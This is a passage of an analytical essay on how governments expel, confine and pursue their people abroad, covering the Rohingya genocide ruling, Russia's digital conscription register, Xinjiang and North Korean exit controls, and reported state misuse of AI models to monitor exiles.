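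Responsible Statecraft's *Millions of Afghans forced to return to a hellscape the world forgot* cites the International Organization for Migration's count of over four million returns from both countries combined since 2023. If only half of them were forced, they would match the two million people whom governments worldwide expelled between 2015 and 2020.

Garrity's three restraints were all weak here. The homeland state did protest, and a Taliban deputy minister called the removals a "serious violation of international norms, humanitarian principles, and Islamic values", according to Arab News' *The Taliban criticize neighboring countries for their mass expulsion of Afghans*. But the Taliban government has few allies, and many of the people it was speaking for had fled from it. Pakistan's foreign office defended the deportations as an exercise of "sovereign domestic laws", according to JURIST's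 *Pakistan's Forced Deportation of Afghan Refugees* (2023). Iran, which ratified the Refugee Convention in 1976 (FIDH, 2025), expelled more people than Pakistan, which has never ratified it.

Western governments had some influence over the expulsions because they had promised to resettle Afghans who had worked with them. Greenhill thinks Pakistan may have been threatening deportations to make them keep that promise, much as Amin had pressured Britain with a three-month deadline. Other countries condemned the expulsions but do not seem to have punished Iran or Pakistan for them.

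Compassion for forcibly displaced people may be declining as their number grows. In early 2025 Greenhill put the total at more than 120 million, up from 82 million in her 2022 essay. Most remain in their own countries, where they do not burden foreign governments.

### The Rohingya and the World Court

Myanmar has expelled the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, four times: in 1978, 1991–92, 2012–13 and 2016–18. Bangladesh took in most of them. According to Greenhill, Bangladesh twice used the refugees to coerce Myanmar, from the late 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and succeeded both times. Myanmar took most of the refugees back. This is about as much as a neighbour's pressure can achieve without a war, but it did not prevent the next expulsion.

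In August 2017 Myanmar's army answered attacks by Rohingya militants with massacres, rape and arson, and more than 700,000 people fled. Bangladesh again did not use force, which is unsurprising. Under the model based on Salehyan's figures, a country hosting 1.2 million refugees, as Bangladesh does now, has about a 3% chance a year of starting a dispute with the country they came from, or about one in four over nine years.

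Gambia, a West African country far from Myanmar, did act. In 2019, with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. The judges ruled in 2022 that Gambia did not have to show that the alleged crimes had affected it, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others keeping it. A state can therefore take a persecuting government to court even if it has received no refugees and, being uninvolved, does not have much to lose.

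On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has held a state responsible for that crime. The court estimated that the army had killed about 10,000 Rohingya and found that it had burned all or part of 392 villages, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Myanmar argued that it had been fighting insurgents, but the judges said that an intent to destroy the group can coexist with a military aim, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely, report on this within two years, and pay compensation where it cannot restore what they lost. It has not yet set the amount.

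The next day a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president said the ruling was unfair because the judges were not unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). The president, Min Aung Hlaing, commanded the army in 2017 and seized power in 2021. On 26 November, Outlook India's *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?* (2026) reported that he would not comply with parts of the ruling.

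The World Court cannot enforce its judgment that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya. Gambia can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but the Council has never used that power for any of the court's rulings, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The American government had warned the court in October against lowering the standard of proof for genocide. Myanmar's government could not bring the Rohingya home by itself even if it wanted to, because a rebel force called the Arakan Army now holds most of the territory they fled, and Human Rights Watch accuses it of grave abuses against them too. The ruling came nine years after the killings, but it could still hurt Myanmar economically if other states respond to it. Antonia Mulvey, who runs a legal charity, told the American radio network NPR, in a report republished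 by WGCU, that they should now review their trade with Myanmar, including sales of arms and jet fuel.

### Does better monitoring change the response?

Some hope that AI will strengthen outside pressure by making atrocities impossible to hide. Software can compare satellite images of thousands of villages before and after an attack, translate testimony and sort videos, which used to take analysts weeks or months. If a government's crimes become visible within days, other states might respond sooner.

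Myanmar is a discouraging test, though most of the monitoring there relied on people looking at images. Human Rights Watch published satellite pictures of burning Rohingya villages within weeks of the start of the attacks, while people were still fleeing. UN investigators later used satellite images to count the 392 villages. Governments could see what was happening, but none stopped it. The images were probably useful in court, since an army that bulldozes a burned village cannot delete pictures a foreign satellite has already taken. The judges found the evidence from the UN and human rights groups credible, and found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence as they had ordered in 2020.

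In Darfur, in western Sudan, researchers at Yale University used satellite images to follow the siege of El Fasher and repeatedly warned of a massacre. When the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, took the city in October 2025, the researchers found what looked like bodies and bloodstained ground in new images. The warnings had not led any government to send troops or to make the group's foreign backers stop supplying it.

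The best evidence that monitoring can change a government's behaviour comes from Xinjiang. In August 2018 China denied at the UN that it was running re-education camps there. Researchers had been publishing satellite images of the growing compounds, along with procurement notices and former detainees' accounts, and by October China was calling the camps vocational training centres. In 2021 the United States passed a law barring imports from the region unless importers can show that the goods were made without forced labour. The images made denial harder, but it is impossible to say how much they contributed to these changes, and rivalry with China made American politicians readier to act on the evidence.

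It makes sense that images had more effect there than in Myanmar. Monitoring adds most when the victims cannot get out, as in Stalin's deportations, because no refugees arrive to tell anyone. In 1971 the Indian government learned of the exodus from the ten million people who crossed its border, without needing satellites. But monitoring cannot give a neighbour the same reason to act that refugees do. India had to pay for the camps every day, whereas a foreign minister can ignore pictures of a prison without facing any such expense.

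Better monitoring can also help governments that mainly want to keep refugees out. Greenhill recommends that governments watch conditions in unstable countries more closely so that they can start diplomacy before people flee. This early warning also gives them time to close their borders. Poland has built a steel barrier along its border with Belarus for about $415 million and restricted asylum there, and several EU states have added surveillance and guards. Detected crossings on the EU's eastern land borders fell by 37% in 2025, according to EU border agency figures cited by Banulescu-Bogdan. Turning people back gives destination countries less reason to care how those people's own governments treat them.

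## Can AI and digital records close the exits?

Most autocracies let some citizens travel and stop others. To do this, a government has to decide whom to stop, find out who is planning to leave, recognise those people at the border, and watch the land between the official crossings. Computers help with all of these tasks, but much of the help comes from ordinary databases rather than AI.

### What exit control involves

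A government can use an ordinary database to pick out the people it wants to keep in the country if it can state a rule, such as men under 31 with an unanswered summons, or people with unpaid court debts. Collecting the records and sharing them between agencies is tedious but not difficult. AI is useful when no simple rule picks out the right people. A government might want to keep every engineer whose work could help an enemy, and a language model could find them by reading papers and job histories. The government could also use the model to try to list secret critics, as Amodei fears. The calibration dilemma means that such a list would include many harmless people, but a government can tolerate more mistakes when it bars people from travel than when it arrests them, because someone wrongly barred may lose only a holiday.

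People who plan to emigrate tend to leave traces for months. They renew passports, book visa appointments, sell flats and take their children out of school. A state that collects these records can search them for combinations that suggest someone is preparing to leave, and AI could also look for signs in private messages. Someone running from arrest may decide in an evening and leave no trace. But a government doesn't need to know the travel plans of people already on its watchlist, because it can stop them at the airport. Advance warning helps mainly with people who would avoid the official crossings.

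A border guard can check a passport number on a computer, but this fails if the traveller is carrying somebody else's passport. West Berlin students used other people's passports to get some East Germans out soon after the Wall went up. Software that compares the traveller's face with a stored photograph makes this much harder.

In open country, the government needs fences, guards and sensors rather than a database. AI can tell a person from a deer in camera footage, so one guard can watch a much longer stretch of border.

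### Russia's register of summonses

Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country after Vladimir Putin ordered a mobilisation in September 2022. Men could also stay and ignore the summons, risking a 3,000-rouble fine, according to *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as nonsense* (2026) by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. The government has since raised the maximum fine tenfold and built an electronic register of everyone liable for military service. The register includes each man's address, job, education, health, property, taxes and court history, and enlistment offices ask hospitals and colleges for data to fill it, according to *Electronic military register* by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

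Since April 2023 Russia's law on military duty, *FZ 53* (1998), has barred conscripts who receive a summons from leaving the country. A digital register produces the ban automatically, a military commissar signs it electronically, and the system sends it to the security service, the interior ministry and the man's account on the state services website. A summons counts as served seven days after the enlistment office posts it, whether or not he has seen it, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts*. Officials previously had to hand him a paper summons, so he could avoid being served by living somewhere other than his registered address.

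In the 2023 text, the ban on leaving the country began when the summons counted as served. According to EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, it now starts on the day the conscription office posts the summons, so a man can lose the right to leave a week before the law presumes he knows about the summons. If he still hasn't reported 20 days after the date in the summons, he also faces bans on driving, borrowing money and registering property.

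The government took about three years to make this work. The register opened in three regions in November 2024 and officially went national in May 2025. But in December 2025 the lawyer Artem Klyga said that most people with summonses could still leave without trouble, according to Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). A cyberattack on the developer had also revealed that somebody could quietly delete chosen men from the records. The problem was therefore partly the officials who controlled the list, which better border software would not have fixed.

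Enforcement became stricter after the full launch in March 2026. Russians whose government had barred them from travelling had long been able to cross into Belarus with few checks and fly on from Minsk. In April, Belarusian guards at Minsk airport stopped a Russian conscript who was trying to reach Georgia or Armenia, the first such case that lawyers knew of. A spokesperson for the Belarusian border service said the two countries had a "common database" showing whether a Russian was allowed to leave. According to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Tinerii ruși nu mai pot fugi de armată prin Belarus*, a lawyer for the Belarusian rights group Viasna told Radio Free Europe that Russia and Belarus had been joining their databases since 2015 and had had a working system since 2020. Belarus also keeps a no-exit list of its own citizens. In July 2026 its president signed a decree to improve the exchange of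 that data between government bodies, according to BelTA's *Belarusian President amends travel restriction database rules* (2026).

Belarus's cooperation also affects people who are not conscripts. On 1 May police at Minsk airport detained Ivan Lyubshin, a Russian who had served five years in prison for an internet comment and wanted to emigrate, according to Meduza's *Пограничники начали записывать паспортные данные тех, кто въезжает и выезжает из России* (2026). He was due to spend another eight years under police supervision, and after his return to Russia the authorities opened a criminal case against him for evading it. That week, Russian guards on the Belarusian border caused queues by copying travellers' passport details into an Excel spreadsheet.

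### How many men the register stops

The best figures come from Idite Lesom ("Go by the Forest"), a rights group that helps Russians avoid military service. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to cross the border contacted it. Guards stopped 23 of them and 50 got out, according to *В РФ призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из страны* (2026), published by the Belarusian opposition news site Charter 97. Guards stopped seven of the 11 conscripts who tried to leave through Belarus.

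These men chose to contact the group, so 23 out of 73 can't be taken as the rate for all conscripts. Men who cross without trouble have little reason to write to a rights group, which makes the system look stricter than it is. The figures could also understate its strictness, because they leave out men who saw a ban in the register and stayed at home, and because men who took advice may have chosen better routes. Even with a random sample of 73, the true rate could be between about 21% and 42%.

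In the toy calculation of external costs, a fifth of the people a government targeted left the country, which cost it $40 million a year. If a register stopped 23 out of every 73 people trying to leave, about 13.7% of those targeted would get out and the loss would fall to $27 million. The government would have to stop nine out of ten to reach the 2% used in the second version of the calculation. Russia's system was well short of that in August, though any men who don't try to leave because they expect to fail would further reduce the share who get out.

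Several men learned of their bans only at passport control. One checked the register before flying from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban. The guards told him he couldn't leave, and a few minutes later the ban appeared online. Another, who had lived in Indonesia for years, came home for a two-week visit and could not go back. An enlistment office in Novosibirsk lifted one man's ban, but two days later the border computer still showed it and the guards turned him away again. One conscript crossed by land into Kazakhstan even though the register listed a ban against him.

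Guards at Krasnodar airport stopped a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region because the register wrongly recorded that he had failed to answer a summons in November 2025, according to *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам*, an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, points out that the automatic exit ban does not even apply to reservists. It also describes dozens of complaints on the morning of 30 November 2026 from men who had suddenly faced restrictions, some over appointments they had missed in January.

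The register makes it harder to hide inside Russia as well. Estate agents in Vladivostok have begun asking male clients for an extract from the register before a sale, according to The Insider's *Федеральная нотариальная палата РФ разослала регионам письмо об ограничениях*. A notary in Moscow made a man log in and show that he had no current summons.

Most Russians can still leave. They made 660,300 trips to Georgia between July and September 2026, amid rumours of another mobilisation, according to The Moscow Times' *Рекордное за 17 лет число россиян выехало в Грузию, Армению и Сербию* (2026). That was 43% more than in the same months of 2022, when the last mobilisation began. Trips to Armenia and Serbia also reached records. These border service figures count crossings, including a great many holidays, and Rzeczpospolita's *Strach przed mobilizacją w Rosji. Setki tysięcy wyjazdów do trzech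 państw* cautions that they do not show how many people stayed abroad.

Everything in these accounts could work without AI. Russia needed years to join up its records, persuade offices to use them and get another country to check them. Now that the system exists, the government could use it quickly in an emergency. If it announced another mobilisation, it could in principle extend the ban to millions of men by changing a rule in the register, whereas East Germany had to string barbed wire through Berlin overnight in 1961. Border staff would still have to cope with the crowds and the errors.

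### Why a list is easier than a prediction

Border control mostly avoids the false alarms that come with predicting dissent, because guards have to establish who a traveller is, which documents can settle. No document can show whether someone will one day lead a revolt.

The simplest check looks up whether one passport number has an entry. An added face comparison checks the traveller against only the photograph belonging to that passport. If the software wrongly rejects him, an officer looks at his face, which takes about a minute.

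Searching for people who may be using false names is harder, because the software has to compare every traveller with everyone on the list. Let L be the number of people on the list and m the chance that the software mistakes one stranger for another. The chance that an innocent traveller sets off an alarm is then roughly L × m. With 10,000 names and m at one in a million,

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01,

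so an airport system with 100,000 travellers a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms. That sounds bad, but an officer can clear most of them by looking at the passport again or taking a fingerprint. At a minute each, this is about 17 hours of work a day, or two or three officers. In tests by the American standards institute NIST, the best programs set to this level of strictness miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches between good photographs. Street cameras do worse, because people look away, wear hats and stand in bad light.

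Most of the remaining errors are in the list. The guards at Krasnodar correctly identified the reservist, but his record was wrong. Better face recognition would only have made them more likely to stop him. A list also misses any critic the government has not noticed. If the government uses AI to find those critics first, the false alarms return, though each one now results in a refused trip.

### Xinjiang between 2016 and 2019

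The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang used much blunter methods on the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. In 2016 police across the region told residents to hand in their passports. Anyone who wanted to travel then had to ask for their passport back, which alerted the police in advance, as applying for an exit visa would. That summer, one prefecture had also begun to demand DNA samples and voice recordings from people applying for travel documents.

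The police also used their data platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to send officers lists of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app and described it in a 2019 report. The people the system flagged included those with relatives abroad and those with links to any of 26 "sensitive" countries, including Turkey, Kazakhstan and Malaysia.

According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 as the China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to the camps and held another 706 on criminal charges. Another bulletin from the same month covered people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens or obtained documents at Chinese embassies. It ordered officers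 to arrest any they could not clear of suspicion as soon as they crossed the border.

In Xinjiang, the government punished people for leaving or trying to leave. A leaked list from Karakax county, which gives the reasons for detaining several hundred people, includes some whose recorded offence was applying for a passport. This went further than the punishment of applicants in Cuba and the Soviet Union, because many of the Xinjiang applicants had applied legally years before, when the government was issuing passports fairly freely, and could not have known they would be punished for it.

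It is hard to say how much the platform added to the passport recall. The rules for flagging people were mostly simple, so modern AI probably played a small part. The recall alone would have stopped nearly all legal departures. The data did let the authorities reach people who had already travelled and come home, whom a border check can't catch.

The documents that describe the platform date from before 2020, and outsiders know much less about how it works now. Chinese officials announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but by then courts had given many Uyghurs long prison sentences. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2025 that the authorities were now letting some Uyghurs make short trips abroad to named destinations, with relatives at home serving as a kind of guarantee that they would return. The travelers also had to avoid contact with activists. The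 state's hold on their families seems to be the main control here, and it requires the state to know who their relatives are, which any population register shows.

### Exit bans in the rest of China

China's 2012 exit and entry law lets officials stop any citizen whose departure they think might endanger national security or interests. Courts also bar debtors and people in commercial disputes from leaving. The rights group Safeguard Defenders concluded in its 2023 report *Trapped* that the government had repeatedly widened the legal grounds for exit bans since 2018. Reuters found that court records mentioning exit bans rose eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Some of the rise may come from courts publishing more civil cases, but the count also leaves out most bans that police impose on activists, because these seldom reach a court. As in Russia, people often first learn of a ban at the airport.

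The government can also restrict everybody's travel at once by not issuing passports. In the first half of 2021, during the pandemic, it issued 335,000, about 2% of the number for the same months of 2019. Since then, some local authorities have collected passports from teachers and other public employees, who must ask their employer before a private trip abroad. Collecting passports is cheap and doesn't produce false matches.

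AI researchers are a different case, because China values them highly and a rival state would welcome them. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised, but not legally required, leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them to gain leverage over China. The Information reported in the same weeks that some staff at the AI developer DeepSeek had handed their passports to the company. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale.

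All three reports relied on unnamed people, and none describes a published rule for AI researchers in general. They are consistent with the East German files, which show that professionals had the most difficulty getting permission to leave. The people involved are probably few enough for officials to list by hand.

### North Korea

No government has closed its exits more completely than North Korea, and it did so mostly with fences and guns. South Korea's Unification Ministry publishes the number of North Koreans who arrive each year:

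| Year | Arrivals in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 |
| 2011 | 2,706 |
| 2012 | 1,502 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |
| 2025 | 224 |

The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell by almost half in the year after Kim Jong Un took power, when the government tightened its patrols along the Chinese border. It fell by 94% between 2019 and 2021, after the country sealed itself off against Covid. In August 2020 guards received orders to shoot anyone who entered a buffer zone along the border. Human Rights Watch used satellite images to count more than 480 kilometres of new fencing between 2020 and 2023 in the stretches it examined. North Korea began to let its own citizens home from abroad in August 2023, but arrivals in the South are still about a fifth of the 2019 level. Many of those who arrive had crossed into China years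 earlier, so this figure overstates how many people are now leaving North Korea.

Technology probably matters more on the Chinese side of the border. North Koreans who flee have to cross China without papers, usually to reach South-East Asia. Train tickets there require an identity document, stations check travellers' faces against it, and cameras cover most towns. China treats escapees as illegal migrants and sends them back, including more than 500 in October 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. Cameras that China installed to watch its own citizens can therefore help to stop North Koreans from escaping. Their effect on the fall in escapes can't be separated from that of the fences, because surveillance and fencing both became stricter over the same few years.

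### On the other side of the border

A person who gets past his own country's guards still has to get into another country. The Russians in the border figures went to places that let them in without a visa, but most people who flee repression don't have that option. Afghans and Eritreans need a visa for nearly every rich country, and consulates refuse many applicants who seem likely to stay. Airlines face fines for carrying passengers without the right papers, so check-in staff turn them away. In the bandit model, these barriers raise F, the one-off cost of flight, even if the repressive state does nothing.

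Rich countries have recently added biometric checks. In October 2025 the EU began replacing passport stamps for non-EU visitors with the Entry/Exit System, which stores their fingerprints and photographs. The United States has photographed foreign travellers on entry for years, and since December 2025 a federal rule has let it photograph all of them on departure too. In June 2026 new rules added facial images to Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers and irregular migrants, and lowered the minimum age for inclusion from 14 to six.

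A refugee can still ask for asylum after reaching the territory. But fugitives have often travelled on false papers, which is partly why the Refugee Convention limits the penalties for illegal entry. Biometrics make false papers much less useful. Others, fearing that an asylum claim will get back to their government, have escaped by arriving on a tourist visa and quietly staying. The biometric Entry/Exit System identifies them automatically once their 90 days are up.

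The evidence suggests that surveillance at one crossing often moves people to other routes. In 2002 Spain began to install radar and infrared cameras along the Strait of Gibraltar. Over the next few years the boats shifted to the Canary Islands, a far longer and more dangerous trip from West Africa, and almost 32,000 people landed there in 2006. After Britain and France fenced and guarded the port of Calais and the Channel Tunnel, migrants who had hidden in lorries turned to small boats. About 300 people crossed the Channel that way in 2018 and nearly 46,000 in 2022, though smugglers' growing skill with boats must explain part of the increase.

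The United States put surveillance towers in southern Arizona in the 2000s. Samuel Chambers, Geoffrey Boyce and colleagues calculated how much energy a walker would use on each possible route through one busy corridor, and compared the results with the places where searchers had found human remains. The locations of the towers, the routes and the deaths were significantly correlated, which fits with people walking through harder country to stay out of sight. Their method can't show how many people gave up trying to cross.

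Barriers stop some people. In *Fenced Out* (2020), the economist Benjamin Feigenberg used the timing of American fence-building to estimate its effect on Mexican migration. A new fence cut migration by 27% among residents of the adjacent Mexican municipality and by up to 35% among people from farther away. Some migrants switched to other crossing points, but not enough to cancel the effect, and the fence deterred low-skilled people most. But this was a physical fence, and most of these migrants wanted work. People who fear prison or death at home would presumably accept more risk.

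Policy seems to change the number of border crossings more than sensors do. American border agents caught about 250,000 people crossing from Mexico in December 2023, and about 238,000 in the whole year to September 2025. The towers and cameras changed little between those periods, but Mexico stepped up its own policing and the United States all but ended asylum at the border, so there was much less to gain by crossing.

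What happens to people who are caught also determines how much good cameras do. Suppose patrols catch 80% of those who try to cross. If they simply send people back and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through within three attempts is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

and within ten attempts it is 89%. In 2021, when American agents were quickly expelling migrants to Mexico under a pandemic rule, about 27% of the people they caught had been caught more than once that year. If the first failure means a labour camp, as it can in North Korea, few people get a second attempt and the chance stays near 20%. The same camera therefore holds people in much better than it keeps them out.

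This may be why rich countries pay poorer ones to stop migrants before they set off. Arrivals in the Canary Islands reached a record of nearly 47,000 in 2024. They fell by more than half in 2025, after the EU promised Mauritania €210 million and Mauritanian police began to detain and expel large numbers of migrants. The EU has also funded biometric population registers in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, partly to make it easier to identify and return migrants from those countries. Both governments could use the same registers to identify anyone they wanted to stop at their own borders.

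## Can governments reach people who have already left?

Gibbon's fugitive was free to complain once he was abroad. A government that drives out a journalist gains little if she keeps publishing from Berlin and people at home keep reading her. Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, argues that regimes pursue exiles to stop them mobilising from abroad.

The East German calculation, in which the government saved $5,000 a year on each of the 4,000 opponents it released, left out the harm that exiles can do from abroad. If each exile does the regime $8,000 of harm a year, releasing them costs the government 4,000 × ($8,000 − $5,000), or $12 million a year. If it can halve that harm by harassing the exiles, at $1,000 a head each year, it breaks even. If AI cuts the price of harassment to $100 a head, it gains $3.6 million a year. On these made-up figures, cheaper harassment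 helps the government, but most of the improvement comes from harassment halving the harm, which it does even at the higher price.

### The older methods

Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Saudi Arabia's Istanbul consulate in 2018. In January 2025 a Thai gunman killed a former Cambodian opposition legislator in Thailand, and the Thai police are still looking for two Cambodian suspects, one with ties to the former prime minister Hun Sen. According to CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026), some states now hire criminal networks for such killings, which presumably makes it harder to prove who ordered them.

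Other governments kidnap people, often with local help. The Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye disappeared in Nairobi in November 2024 and reappeared in Uganda, where he is on trial for treason. Kenya first denied involvement and then admitted that its police had helped.

Putting pressure on relatives takes far fewer resources. Police visit an exile's parents, who then call and ask her to stop speaking out. A government can also refuse to renew exiles' passports. In 2023 Belarus told its embassies to stop issuing passports, so a Belarusian in Warsaw whose passport expires has to go home for a new one or live without one.

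Interpol, which passes information between police forces, cannot arrest anyone. But a member government can ask it to circulate a Red Notice, a request to find and hold a wanted person, and border guards elsewhere may act on it. The unit that checks these requests has 45 staff for more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or about one per person per working day, on top of other alerts, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*. Interpol added checks on Russia's requests after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but leaked files showed it still approved 90% of them. People named in them who complained won about half the time. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova over a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her over the same notice in September 2025. Interpol cancelled it the following February.

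The American rights group Freedom House's annual count, by Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, records 1,375 physical incidents of repression abroad between 2014 and 2025, by at least 54 governments. China was responsible for the most, with 272 of the 1,219 incidents recorded by the end of 2024 (22%). In 2025, China, Vietnam and Russia were responsible for the most incidents, and Freedom House added six governments to the list: Afghanistan, Benin, Georgia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

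Freedom House counted 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025*, described this as a higher rate than before, but the total fell by about a fifth from the 160 that Freedom House gave for 2024 in *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025). The number of governments responsible rose from 23 to 30. A single mass deportation can change the yearly total considerably, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

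The database leaves out hacking, online threats and calls to relatives, which are probably far more common than kidnapping. It therefore cannot show whether AI is making the repression of people abroad worse.

### What governments have done with AI

Reports from AI companies are the best evidence of how governments use AI against exiles, because the companies can see what their users type. But each company's reports cover only the accounts it noticed on its own service.

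Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations in China, Iran and west Africa that the company shut down between January and July 2026. The targets included pro-democracy figures from Hong Kong, Tibetan and Falun Gong communities across Asia, and overseas opponents of the Iranian government, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says China, Iran Among Countries That Have Used AI*. Iranian users developed a way to identify people from their social media accounts. A contractor for Mali's security authorities had Claude design the software for an intelligence system, a job that would once have needed a team of engineers.

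According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a Chinese operation that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used to have "many teams of analysts" and now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Chinese users also had Claude rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and pick candidates for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Many of those people may live in China, but watching a diaspora also involves reading and sorting posts, which used to require staff with the right languages and which language models do well.

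Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked these cases. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) points out that every case discussed in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) comes from Anthropic's report. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

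OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how somebody connected with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, one province had 300 operators and others had similar teams. The reports also described operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that his statements were illegal, and spreading a fake obituary of another dissident, Jie Lijian. OpenAI found an obituary that fitted the claim, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the rumour in 2023.

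People did most of this work. The reports mention AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content, but people can write a hoax about someone's death without a language model, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the posts it traced. The results were often weak. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

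OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group, probably working for a private company with provincial governments as clients. The group asked the model for insults aimed at Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, whose X account spread news of the White Paper protests outside China. The model refused to write personal attacks on him, and most of the group's posts drew little or no response.

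A refusal may not stop much, though. In the first case, ChatGPT declined to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign went ahead anyway, and within weeks the user asked ChatGPT to tidy up a report on it. The police teams also said they were testing Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can see the prompts or close the account. Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to notify victims and preserve evidence as well as refuse. Notification may be the most useful of these, since a company that finds a list of targets may be the only outsider that knows who is on it.

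### What remains a fear

In *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law describe many more possible uses. They acknowledge that the paper mixes real examples with hypothetical ones, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a digital attack involved AI. Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware, does not currently depend on AI. Their later summary, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), describes tools that "have been, or could be" used in this way.

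A smear campaign against Rushan Abbas, who runs the Campaign for Uyghurs in the United States, included a deepfake video. Her organisation blames the Chinese government. An Egyptian system scans social media for 26 topics and may also cover Egyptians abroad, though this is only an inference.

Face matching across borders is mostly hypothetical. Police in Moscow and Xinjiang match faces from their own cameras. Harrison and Wisniak warn that a government could do the same with a photograph of a demonstration in another country, though they give no confirmed case. This looks feasible. At the error rate in the airport example, one false match per million strangers, searching 40 million citizens' photographs would return about 40 wrong people along with the right one. If the government searched only the 200,000 citizens it knows to be abroad, the expected number of wrong people would fall to 0.2.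 The real error rate would be higher because crowd pictures are worse than passport photographs, but searching a small diaspora would still produce far fewer false matches than searching a whole country.

Another fear is that once spyware has copied years of messages from a phone, AI could do the reading that people would otherwise have to do. Anthropic has documented AI doing similar work in espionage, where a Russian-speaking group used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, mostly in operations against Ukrainian and other European officials. An exile's phone would be a far smaller job. It would also contain the names of everyone who still talks to her from home, and the government can reach those people.

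Harrison and Wisniak's most alarming claim is that governments could use AI agents to follow a whole diaspora around the clock, score each member as a threat and coordinate the harassment. The thousands of investigations by a single Chinese office suggest that parts of such a system already exist. But a government that used AI to score exiles would face the calibration dilemma too. Wrongly accusing exiles would harm it less than wrongly accusing people at home, because exiles can't riot in its streets, though they might become opponents.

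### Do exiles fall silent?

Some governments do reach people who have left, mostly through methods older than AI, but the silence they impose can end suddenly when a ruler is most vulnerable. The sociologist Dana Moss interviewed Libyan, Syrian and Yemeni activists in the United States and Britain for *The Arab Spring Abroad* (2021). Before 2011, fear for relatives at home and suspicion of informers kept most Libyan and Syrian opponents from speaking in public. When the uprisings began, many spoke out for the first time, some because the regime had already hurt their families and they felt they had nothing left to protect.

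For a 2024 report, Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from China and Hong Kong in Europe and North America. Almost a third said that officials had harassed their relatives. Harrison and Wisniak mention a Yemeni activist in Belgium whose hacked wedding photographs, showing her without a hijab, ended up online. She began to censor herself and cut back her work. They also cite a finding that 40% of women journalists who reported digital threats or harassment had stopped covering certain stories, but that figure isn't limited to exiles.

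All of this evidence comes from interviews with people who are willing to talk, so it misses those whom fear has silenced completely and may overrepresent those with the worst stories. Nobody seems to have compared exiles targeted using AI with exiles targeted in other ways.

According to the Chinese police reports that OpenAI saw, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether. Officials have an incentive to claim this when writing to their superiors. Teacher Li's account was still active at the end of November 2025, as were two others listed as targets in the reports, although X had restricted one of them.

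Harrison and Wisniak also think the mere possibility of face recognition keeps some people in free countries away from protests and cultural events. If so, as AI becomes better known, it could frighten exiles before governments learn to use it well. People at home can test whether their government is bluffing by seeing whether the police come. But if police visit an exile's mother after a demonstration, the exile can't easily tell whether a camera, an informer or a neighbour's photograph led to the visit.

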